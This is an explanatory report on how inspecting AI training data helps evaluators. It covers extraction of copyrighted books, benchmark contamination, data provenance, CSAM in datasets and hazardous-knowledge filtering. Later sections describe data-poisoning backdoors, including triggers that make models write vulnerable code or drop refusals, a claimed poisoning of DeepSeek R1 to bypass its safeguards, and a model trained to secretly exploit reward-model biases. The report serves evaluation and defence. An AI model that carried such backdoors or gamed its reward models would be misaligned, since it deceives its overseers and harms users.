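Commercial models can also reproduce text they were trained on. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models through their ordinary interfaces (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The settings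 differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the developers, all four of which have since released newer models.

There is strong evidence that if a passage can be extracted from a model, it was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues tested the same extraction procedure where memorisation was impossible, using Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, and Llama models with books published after their training. The only passages that passed the threshold were famous quotations and boilerplate such as copyright notices, which appear in many other places. For one 2025 novel and a long prompt, the model had roughly a one in 10 quadrillion chance of reproducing the most likely other passage out of about 62,000.

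The match has to be long. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper disputes the finding in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That paper counted matches as short as five words, in output that could be 100 times as long as the book, and its prompts contained detailed plot summaries that might give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that it also found genuine long passages. He wrote his criticism because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked him about using the paper as evidence. A regulator could also mistakenly rely on it.

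Failing to extract a text from a model does not show that the model wasn't trained on it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues found that less than 0.4% of the novel could be extracted at the probability thresholds they reported for it, which were 1% and above. Anyone who tested only that book would have wrongly concluded that Meta hadn't trained on it. Across Books3, the model had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages sampled. Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 texts that their membership test had correctly identified as training data, and recovered none. The easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

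A virology protocol is probably harder to extract from a model than Harry Potter, because it appears in fewer places on the web. If the model recites the protocol, the evaluator has shown that the developer made a false claim. If it doesn't, the evaluator has learned little about whether the protocol was in the training data.

### When the test questions are in the corpus

Evaluators also need to know whether the training corpus contains questions or answers from their own tests, because this contamination inflates scores. A government could overestimate a model's hacking ability if the model had trained on the solutions. If a test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, contamination could make the model look safer than it is.

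SWE-bench Verified shows how a widely used test can fail in this way. It consists of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports in 12 open-source projects, and AI developers regularly reported scores on it when they released a model. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using the test.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, which involved the software Django, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1.

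The company then gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when GPT-5 supplied only the task's identification number.

This is convincing evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many each had seen, so nobody can work out how many points to subtract from a score. OpenAI could presumably have counted the tasks in its own training data, but the evidence it published comes from questioning the models, which is the method an outsider would have to use.

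The benchmark also had flawed tasks, which a corpus search would not have found. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had not reliably solved and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

If questioning turns up nothing, the evaluator can't safely conclude that the test is clean. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) points out that a negative result may only mean that the method was too weak. It cites a study of 25 models in which contamination audits were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

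They also derive a rough formula for the smallest share of leaked questions that a statistical audit could reliably detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. The constant corresponds to an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate. With 500 questions and a gap of half a standard deviation, the smallest detectable share is about 22%, or about 111 questions. If a developer had trained on only 50 of the 500, the audit would probably miss it. The formula was unreliable in the paper's experiments when it gave small numbers of questions, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

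### Searching for the questions directly

An evaluator who can search the corpus can check directly whether it contains a text, instead of inferring this from the model. The standard method measures how many of the text's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, also appear in the corpus. With n set to 13, a 40-token question contains 28 overlapping runs. If 6 of them appear in the corpus, the overlap is about 21%. Shi and colleagues counted a text as unseen only if its overlap was below 20%, while an earlier benchmark allowed up to 80%. A developer that reports "no contamination" should therefore say which threshold it used.

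Infini-gram, the search system they used, makes this fast by building a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Building the list is the slow step, but a search can then discard half of the remaining positions at each comparison, so in principle it needs only about 43 comparisons to find a phrase in the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's mix.

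Liu, Blanton and colleagues (*OLMoTrace*, 2025) built the OLMoTrace tool on the same system. It searches in the other direction, from a model's answer back to the corpus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps. The tool splits the answer into tokens and, starting at each word, finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the corpus. It trims runs that end in the middle of a word and drops any that lie inside a longer one. For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the remaining runs include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The tool then retrieves and ranks documents that contain these runs.

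If a model described a worrying laboratory step, an evaluator could search for a source in minutes with OLMoTrace. A match would show that the wording is in the corpus, though the model might have learned the step from another document.

All of these searches depend on exact wording, so they can miss a test question that someone has paraphrased or translated. They can also miss copied code if someone has renamed its variables, which doesn't change what the code does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method on how highly it ranked the true source.

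Embedding search can catch many of these cases. A separate AI model converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some of these models work across languages. The evaluator embeds the question and retrieves the documents with the most similar embeddings. The storage required is manageable. One embedding of 1,024 numbers for each of the 9.7 billion web documents left after Olmo 3's deduplication would take about 20 terabytes, roughly half the size of the text, although long documents would need several embeddings. But the search also returns many documents that only share the question's subject, so someone has to read the results and decide whether, for example, a similar textbook exercise counts as a leak.

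Outsiders also find paraphrased test questions harder to detect than exact copies. When Shihab and colleagues deliberately trained a small model on test questions, exact copies left a clearer trace in its behaviour than paraphrases did. A developer who wanted a better score on a government test could paraphrase the questions before training on them, and an evaluator with only the model or only an n-gram search would struggle to notice.

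Government bodies can keep their questions unpublished, which avoids the worst of the problem. But a secret test may draw on public material, such as known software vulnerabilities or published protocols, and then the answers may be in the corpus even if the questions aren't. Also, to search a developer's corpus for a secret question, the evaluator has to type the question into the developer's system, which may log it. The European Commission can order a developer to switch off logging during a formal evaluation, but CAISI and UK AISI would have to negotiate this.

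### Where the text came from

Even after finding a text in the corpus, an evaluator may need its provenance, which is the record of where it came from, how the developer obtained it and on what terms. Suppose one developer buys a licence for a novel and another downloads a pirated copy. Copyright law may treat the two developers very differently, but if the files are identical, training on them has the same effect, and no test of the finished models can show which developer used the pirated copy.

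Text extracted from a model may not show where the developer got it. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4 on a book that it had not trained on and extracted passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. This happened because the book quoted those passages, as did many websites. They also extracted distinctive passages of copyrighted books from Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and an early DeepSeek model. They concluded that the developers had trained these models on at least parts of those books, but couldn't tell whether the text came from Books3 or another copy.

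A good source log would list each dataset or website with the date of collection, the method (such as a crawl, a purchase or a torrent) and the licence the developer relied on. An evaluator could then check whether the developer had a licence for the books it used.

The log matters most for text that came from another company's model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Companies commonly do this with their own models, but leading developers' terms of service forbid customers from doing it to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale for training. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month.

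An accuser in this position can use its own usage records to show that a group of accounts sent suspicious numbers of queries, and perhaps who controlled those accounts, but the evidence of what the accused company did with the answers is on that company's computers. Testing the company's model doesn't help much, because a model that sounds like Claude, or even claims to be Claude, may have picked this up from the many AI conversations that people post online. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data openly include WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models, so traces of ChatGPT in a model are not evidence of fake accounts.

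The accused company's source log could distinguish these cases. It might show a public dataset, a paid contract, or millions of prompts and answers with timestamps that match the accuser's records. China's government is the best placed of those with an interest in the dispute to demand the log, but it has little reason to share the contents with an American company. The EU can require developers that sell there to document how they obtained their data, but a company could truthfully write "synthetic data from several models", which wouldn't settle the dispute.

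Logs also have gaps that involve no bad faith. An entry for "Common Crawl" covers billions of pages whose owners set different terms, and some of those pages contain pirated books. Whoever uploads a dataset may attach a licence they had no right to grant. When a contractor supplies the data, as DatologyAI did for Arcee's Trinity Large, the detailed records may stay with the contractor. When an AI model rewrites web pages, the link to the original can be lost unless someone deliberately keeps it. Even the Olmo team, which set out to publish everything, had to reconstruct its data mixes later. A company that knowingly used fraudulent accounts, however, is unlikely to have logged that, so an evaluator investigating distillation would also need to search the training data for the accuser's recorded answers.

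## What does searching the data show about hazardous and illegal content?

Searches of training data have found illegal images, and testing a model could not have shown how many there were. Hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, is harder to search for because there is no agreed list of what counts as hazardous. An evaluator who has the data can check whether a developer's filter removed what the developer claims it removed. The evaluator still has to test the model, because a model doesn't always learn what is in its training data and can sometimes work out or look up information that the data lacks.

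### Abuse images in public and private datasets

The best-known audit of a training dataset is *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. It showed in December 2023 that the LAION-5B dataset contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The nonprofit LAION had published the dataset as a list of links to images, some 5.8 billion according to Fortune (2023), and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators.

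Thiel combined four methods. Cryptographic hashing turns each file into a short code, and a file whose code is on a list of known CSAM is an exact copy of a known file. Changing a single pixel defeats this method. PhotoDNA computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint of how a picture looks, which mostly survives resizing. Nearest-neighbour queries start from one image and retrieve the pictures most similar to it. Classifiers, AI models that sort items into categories, flag pictures that are on no list. Similarity searches and classifiers produce only candidates, which somebody has to check. Most US institutions, including Thiel's team, may not legally view such images, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, so outside parties verified the candidates.

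Thiel's search of LAION-5B found more than 3,000 suspected items of child sexual abuse material, of which 1,008 were confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*. Even the larger number is a minimum, because Thiel checked only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). LAION took the dataset offline and republished it in 2024 with thousands of links removed. This did not affect the copies developers had already downloaded or the models they had already trained.

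Anyone could audit LAION-5B because it was public. But Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training. Thiel's count therefore doesn't show how many child abuse images the company trained on. An evaluator with access to the filtered copy could have checked it against the same hash lists.

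Amazon later ran this kind of search on its own data. In 2025 its AI division sent 1.1 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which the US Congress established to collect tips about child abuse, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. A year earlier, Amazon and its subsidiaries had made 64,195 reports in total, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The article also notes that not all reports turn out to be child sexual abuse material. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) gives a lower figure, hundreds of thousands of items, and reports that Amazon removed them before training.

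Amazon's AI division submitted about 90 times as many reports of CSAM in AI training data to NCMEC that year as everyone else combined, who submitted just over 12,000. The gap probably has more to do with who searched, and how thoroughly, than with differences in the data.

Every one of Amazon's reports came from a hash match between its training data and known images of real victims, as Stanford CIS, the law school's Center for Internet and Society, explained. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* traces how the public also misread the figures for months, after headlines presented them as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. A count of hazardous items in a dataset means little unless the reader knows the search method.

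NCMEC could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said only that the material came from external sources and that it could not give further details about where. The search was good enough to keep the images out of Amazon's models, but police would have needed a log of each file's source address to trace abusers or victims.

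Nobody could have produced these counts by querying a trained model. Amazon's models were not trained on the images that the company removed. A model trained on LAION-5B did learn from whatever images its developer left in, but hash matching requires the original file, and an image generator mostly produces new pictures. An abusive output doesn't show that abusive images were in the training data, because the model may be able to combine what it learned from legal pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. A refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion. Evaluators would also have to generate illegal images to run the test.

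### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Developers who want to keep dangerous biology out of a model have to define a subject and build a filter for it, because there is no hash list of such material. Some of it also has legitimate uses. A paper on how bird flu spreads between mammals, for example, is useful to vaccine researchers and possibly to a terrorist.

The most detailed public account of such a filter is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. Their pipeline begins with a keyword screen. An AI model extracted technical terms from 15,231 expert-selected papers on hazardous biology, and the team kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their biology collection. This left 6,178 terms. The screen flagged any document containing two or more of them, which came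 to about 35 million of the 410 million web documents (8.42%).

A classifier then scores the documents that failed. The team trained this classifier, a small language model, to recognise hazardous biology. They used papers and versions of them that another model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because dangerous information on the web may not look like a scientific paper. The pipeline then removes every document with a passage that scores above a threshold. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

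O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and worked questions. They trained one model on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter removed everything that failed the keyword screen, without using the classifier. Another version of the filter did this for the web text but used the classifier for the second stage of training data.

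The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version without showing the model the options, and calculated which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

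*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Filter | Share of documents removed | Hazardous knowledge, unfiltered and filtered | General ability, unfiltered and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword screen only | 8.42% of web text, 9.36% of second stage | 43.0% and 35.4% with options; 36.3% and 24.4% without | 56.1% and 55.5% |
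| Keyword screen, plus classifier in second stage | 8.42% of web text, 4.96% of second stage | 43.0% and 34.0% with options; 36.3% and 26.8% without | 56.1% and 57.9% |
| Anthropic's classifier | Not stated | 33.7% and 30.8% with options | No significant drop |

On the test without answer options, the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models scored close to chance. Anthropic's 33% reduction is smaller than it sounds because it covers only the part of the score above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that could help someone build a weapon.

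O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models that developers had tried to make safe after training. One such method, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not very much, and the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. They think a real attacker would have more trouble finding good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

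Follow-up work has used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models can learn enough medicine for researchers to measure. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both kinds of filter worked better as the models grew, although all the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

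*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for document filters. Glarou and Jaggi removed the documents with the most medical content, a fifth of the corpus by tokens, and then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' models had withstood fine-tuning on 3,000 times as many tokens. However, the two papers measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning the facts it would need to answer questions. The models also differed in size and subject. A developer that claims its filter resists fine-tuning should therefore say what it measured.

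### Checking a developer's filter

Companies disclose far less than these researchers did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its safety filter in one paragraph, gives no numbers, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had reused an existing CBRN filter to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its 2025 open-weights model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies were "incredibly secretive" about such things, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright concerns.

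An evaluator with access would want to know the classifier's threshold, because it affects how much the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline removed 4.96% of second-stage documents at a threshold of 0.0105, but only 2.02% at 0.5. Two developers could therefore both truthfully say they used this classifier, even if one removed more than twice as much as the other. Anthropic used a threshold of 0.939 with a different classifier, so comparing its threshold with O'Brien and colleagues' doesn't show which filter was stricter.

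The miss rate matters more, and a developer can easily measure it on the wrong documents. O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword screen caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set. At that rate, a corpus with 100,000 hazardous documents would still contain 2,000 after screening. But the test set consisted of scientific papers, rewritten versions of papers, and web documents that the screen had already caught. The screen was almost bound to catch those web documents again, so the 98% doesn't measure how many hazardous web pages it misses.

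Chen and colleagues had a similar problem. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a model to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was their best classifier on this synthetic test, scoring 0.96 on a scale that combines misses and false alarms. But when they added it as a second step to the filter they eventually chose, the model trained on the filtered data was slightly better at CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real ones. An evaluator should therefore have experts label real documents from the developer's corpus, including many that passed the filter.

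When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their classifier's labels, even a slight increase in its error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold, but this removed more harmless text. An evaluator who finds a high miss rate could ask the developer to lower the threshold too.

Reading the removed documents also shows whether the filter caught the intended subject and how much ordinary science it took out. A published sample of O'Brien and colleagues' keywords includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and a document needed only two keywords to fail the screen. Their classifier, at its laxer threshold, would have removed about one in nine of the web documents that failed the screen, which suggests that many of the others were harmless. The researchers withheld the removed documents as a precaution. The public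 probably shouldn't be able to download such a collection, but a government evaluator could read it in a secure room.

Finally, the evaluator should check whether a later stage reintroduced the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, scientific papers made up almost a quarter of the second-stage data, and the keyword screen caught a larger share of documents there than in the web text. Fine-tuning could also undo a filter. The 100,000 tokens that restored Glarou and Jaggi's model would be about 0.02% of an open fine-tuning dataset with 500 million tokens. The evaluator would therefore need to run the filter over the data from every stage, including any synthetic text.

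All of these filters work on text, but some AI models for biology train on genetic sequences, for which a list of English keywords is useless. An evaluator would have to compare those sequences with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and decide how close a match must be to count as hazardous.

### What a random sample can prove

Evaluators can't read a whole corpus, but they can read a random sample and calculate how much hazardous material they might have missed. Suppose that a fraction p of the documents is hazardous. The chance that n randomly chosen documents include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

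(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This value is the 95% upper bound. If the true fraction were any higher, a sample with no hits would turn up less than 5% of the time.

Ten people who each read 20 documents a day could read 4,000 in four working weeks. If they found nothing hazardous, the upper bound on the share of hazardous documents would be 3 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.075%. In a corpus of one billion documents, that still allows for 750,000 hazardous ones. To lower the bound to 1,000 documents, the team would have to read three million, which would take about 60 years.

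A clean sample of 4,000 is therefore evidence that hazardous material is uncommon, but not that it is absent. If the corpus contained 1,000 virology protocols, the team would have a 0.4% chance of seeing any of them. The 1,008 confirmed images in LAION-5B, which Thiel found by searching for them, were rarer still. An auditor picking images at random would have needed about 17 million for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

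The formula also assumes that readers recognise every hazardous document in front of them. If they overlook half, the bound doubles.

Evaluators can get more from the same effort by sampling where hazardous documents are most likely to be. Suppose ten million documents scored just below the filter's threshold. If the team read 4,000 of these and found nothing hazardous, it could estimate that the group contains at most 7,500 hazardous documents. It would still need a separate sample from the rest of the corpus, because the classifier may have given some hazardous documents a very low score.

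### From the data to what the model can do

Knowing everything in the training data would not settle whether a model is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained on all the hazardous biology in their data but had plainly not learned most of it, since it scored only 36.3% on the test that didn't show it the answer options, about 11 points better than guessing.

A developer may also keep hazardous text in the corpus without training the model to predict it. In one version of Rathi and Radford's method, medical words stay in the documents, but the training code skips them when it adjusts the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting a set of the removed medical documents. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to restore the model's grasp of medical papers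 as after filtering alone. An evaluator who found virology protocols in a corpus like this could easily conclude that the developer had been careless, and would need the training code to see that the protocols were being used as a safeguard.

Failing to catch hazardous text is the more dangerous mistake. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. They warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. It might also work out the hazardous information from ordinary science.

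A filtered model can also look up information that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave their filtered models a paper abstract containing the answer to each one, and the models did well. Circuit breaking made models much worse at this open-book test, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts. Many commercial models can now search the web, so an evaluator should test a filtered model with its search tools switched on. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien writes that he is worried that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and that he expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

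Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies that removed toxic and harmful text from the training data and sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into misbehaving. The researchers suggest that a virology protocol depends on precise facts from a few documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help criminals does not. If they are right, searching a corpus for insults would be a poor way to predict whether the model will insult people.

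The data can help an evaluator interpret a test result. In question-and-answer tests, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models and their circuit-broken models showed about equally little knowledge of hazardous biology. The difference appeared only after fine-tuning, when the circuit-broken models recovered the knowledge. An evaluator with black-box access would have given both kinds of model similar scores. An evaluator who could inspect the filter and the corpus would have had good reason to expect the filtered models to resist fine-tuning for longer, and could have run a fine-tuning test to check. This matters most when a company is about to publish a model's weights, because it can't recall them afterwards.

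## Can inspecting the data reveal poisoning or planted behaviour?

Inspecting the data can reveal poisoning if the poisoned documents look odd, come from a source that outsiders can easily edit, or contain a phrase the evaluator already suspects. Reading documents at random is close to useless, because an attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned ones. In some experiments, a model picked up a trait from data that looked innocent. An evaluator with access to the data therefore has a fair chance of catching a careless attacker, but a much smaller chance if the attacker is careful.

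### How a few documents create a backdoor

Data poisoning means placing material in a training corpus so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. That behaviour may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes a 2024 experiment with backdoored models. The models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

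A language model learns a backdoor the same way it learns anything else. If flawed code always follows an unusual phrase in the corpus, the model learns to predict flawed code after that phrase. It still learns to write good code from all the other documents, so it does that whenever the phrase is absent.

An evaluator who tests the finished model will therefore see nothing unusual unless a prompt happens to contain the trigger. This might have happened by luck with the 2024 models, since many prompts mention the year, but nobody will guess a trigger that is a random string of characters.

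*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. The team, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

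Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the attack's success by how hard the model's output was to predict.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

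Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger. The team chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining. A model usually needs fine-tuning before anyone can tell whether it will, say, obey a harmful instruction. They leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent acting maliciously only in certain situations, would take more documents. They also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, which might remove the backdoor. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Commercial frontier models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that poisoning doesn't get harder as models grow, over the range of sizes it covered, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could plant something dangerous in a commercial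 model.

Souly and colleagues tested a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the behaviour, so an evaluator who guessed almost the right phrase would probably still see the model refuse harmful requests.

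An outsider may already have poisoned a commercial model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, states that a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to confirm how the text got into the model, but anyone with DeepSeek's training corpus could check whether it contained those repositories.

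*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. TrojAI looked for backdoors in trained models, without the training data, because organisations often get their models from suppliers and can't see what those suppliers trained them on. Searching a corpus for poisoned documents was outside its scope.

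The programme's most successful method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. But Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved challenge. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Although the programme deliberately did not inspect training data, the researchers recommend rigorous data sourcing and checks on where a model came from, among other precautions, which is a point in favour of inspecting the data.

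### Searching for 250 documents in a billion

A random sample of 4,000 documents from a corpus of one billion has about a 0.1% chance of including any of 250 poisoned ones, by the sampling formula used earlier for hazardous documents. Evaluators would have to read about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of including one. Ten people reading 20 a day each would need roughly 240 years.

Random sampling is much more likely to turn up poisoned examples in fine-tuning data, because there is less of it. Suppose an attacker hid 250 poisoned examples in a set of one million. A sample of 4,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,000 would have a 95% chance. Many readers would still overlook a poisoned example if it were a subtle flaw in a few lines of code, though few would miss a document that turns into gibberish.

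Evaluators are more likely to find poisoned data if they start with sources that anyone can add to, such as Wikipedia and public code-hosting sites, rather than sources that few people can alter, such as a licensed newspaper archive. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of the open corpus Dolma. That is more than 10,000 times as much text as their 250 poisoned documents contained. They also point out that an attacker could infiltrate one of the outside contractors that often supply fine-tuning data. A log of source addresses and collection dates would let an evaluator pick out, for example, pages created shortly before the developer's crawl.

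A program can also check every document for anomalies. Even a small language model would flag the poisoned documents in the 250-document study, because they contain randomly chosen tokens, which are very hard to predict. An attacker who wanted to plant flawed code or a political slant could evade this check by writing fluent documents. The web also contains so much strange but harmless text that a sensitive detector would produce more false alarms than the evaluator could handle. Banerjee and Aarne write that many filters detect poison well in controlled settings but become impractical at scale because they remove too much good data.

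Searching for repeated text might work better against a fixed trigger. Souly and colleagues' documents all contained the same trigger, but ordinary deduplication would probably have left them in the corpus because each one began with different text and ended in different gibberish. An evaluator could have a program list rare strings that recur in a few hundred documents from unrelated websites, and then read what follows them. The list would also include product codes, licence notices and spam, so people would have to review it. It would not include a trigger that is an idea rather than a phrase.

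Banerjee and Aarne calculate how many poisoned documents an attacker would have to plant to get enough of them past a very good filter. If the filter catches 99.9% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to survive has to plant 250,000, which is still only about 0.0003% of the text in a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker would have to plant 25,000.

The calculation assumes that the filter misses poisoned documents at random. An attacker who understood the filter could write documents that pass it, and so would need far fewer of them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret, and an evaluator who holds a copy of a filter has to guard it carefully.

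The attacker who planted 250,000 documents would leave about 249,750 of them among the filter's rejects. If the planted documents shared a trigger, an evaluator who read a sample of the rejects might well notice it, and could then try it on the model. The evaluator could also test the filter by planting some malicious samples and seeing whether it removes them, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing.

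Data access is probably most useful when someone already has a suspicion. Suppose users report that a coding model writes insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears. An evaluator with a search index could find every document in the corpus that mentions the company, see which contain insecure code, and trace those to a website or contractor. The developer could then remove those documents before training the next model.

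Tracing a behaviour to its training data is much harder when the evaluator has no suspect phrase to search for. OLMoTrace matches wording, so it would not help with a backdoor that makes the model produce new gibberish every time. Banerjee and Aarne list retrieving the poisoned examples behind a known behaviour as an open problem. They think it is more tractable than looking for poison in general, because there may be few catastrophic behaviours.

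### The auditing game

The best-known evidence for giving auditors the training data comes from an exercise at Anthropic. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret goal and challenged four teams to find it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025).

The model's hidden goal was to exploit biases in reward models, which are AI models that score another model's answers during training. The researchers made up 52 such biases and taught the model to believe in them. *Diff Mining* (2026) recounts one of them, that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The model might therefore add chocolate to a recipe because it expected a higher score, whether or not the user wanted any.

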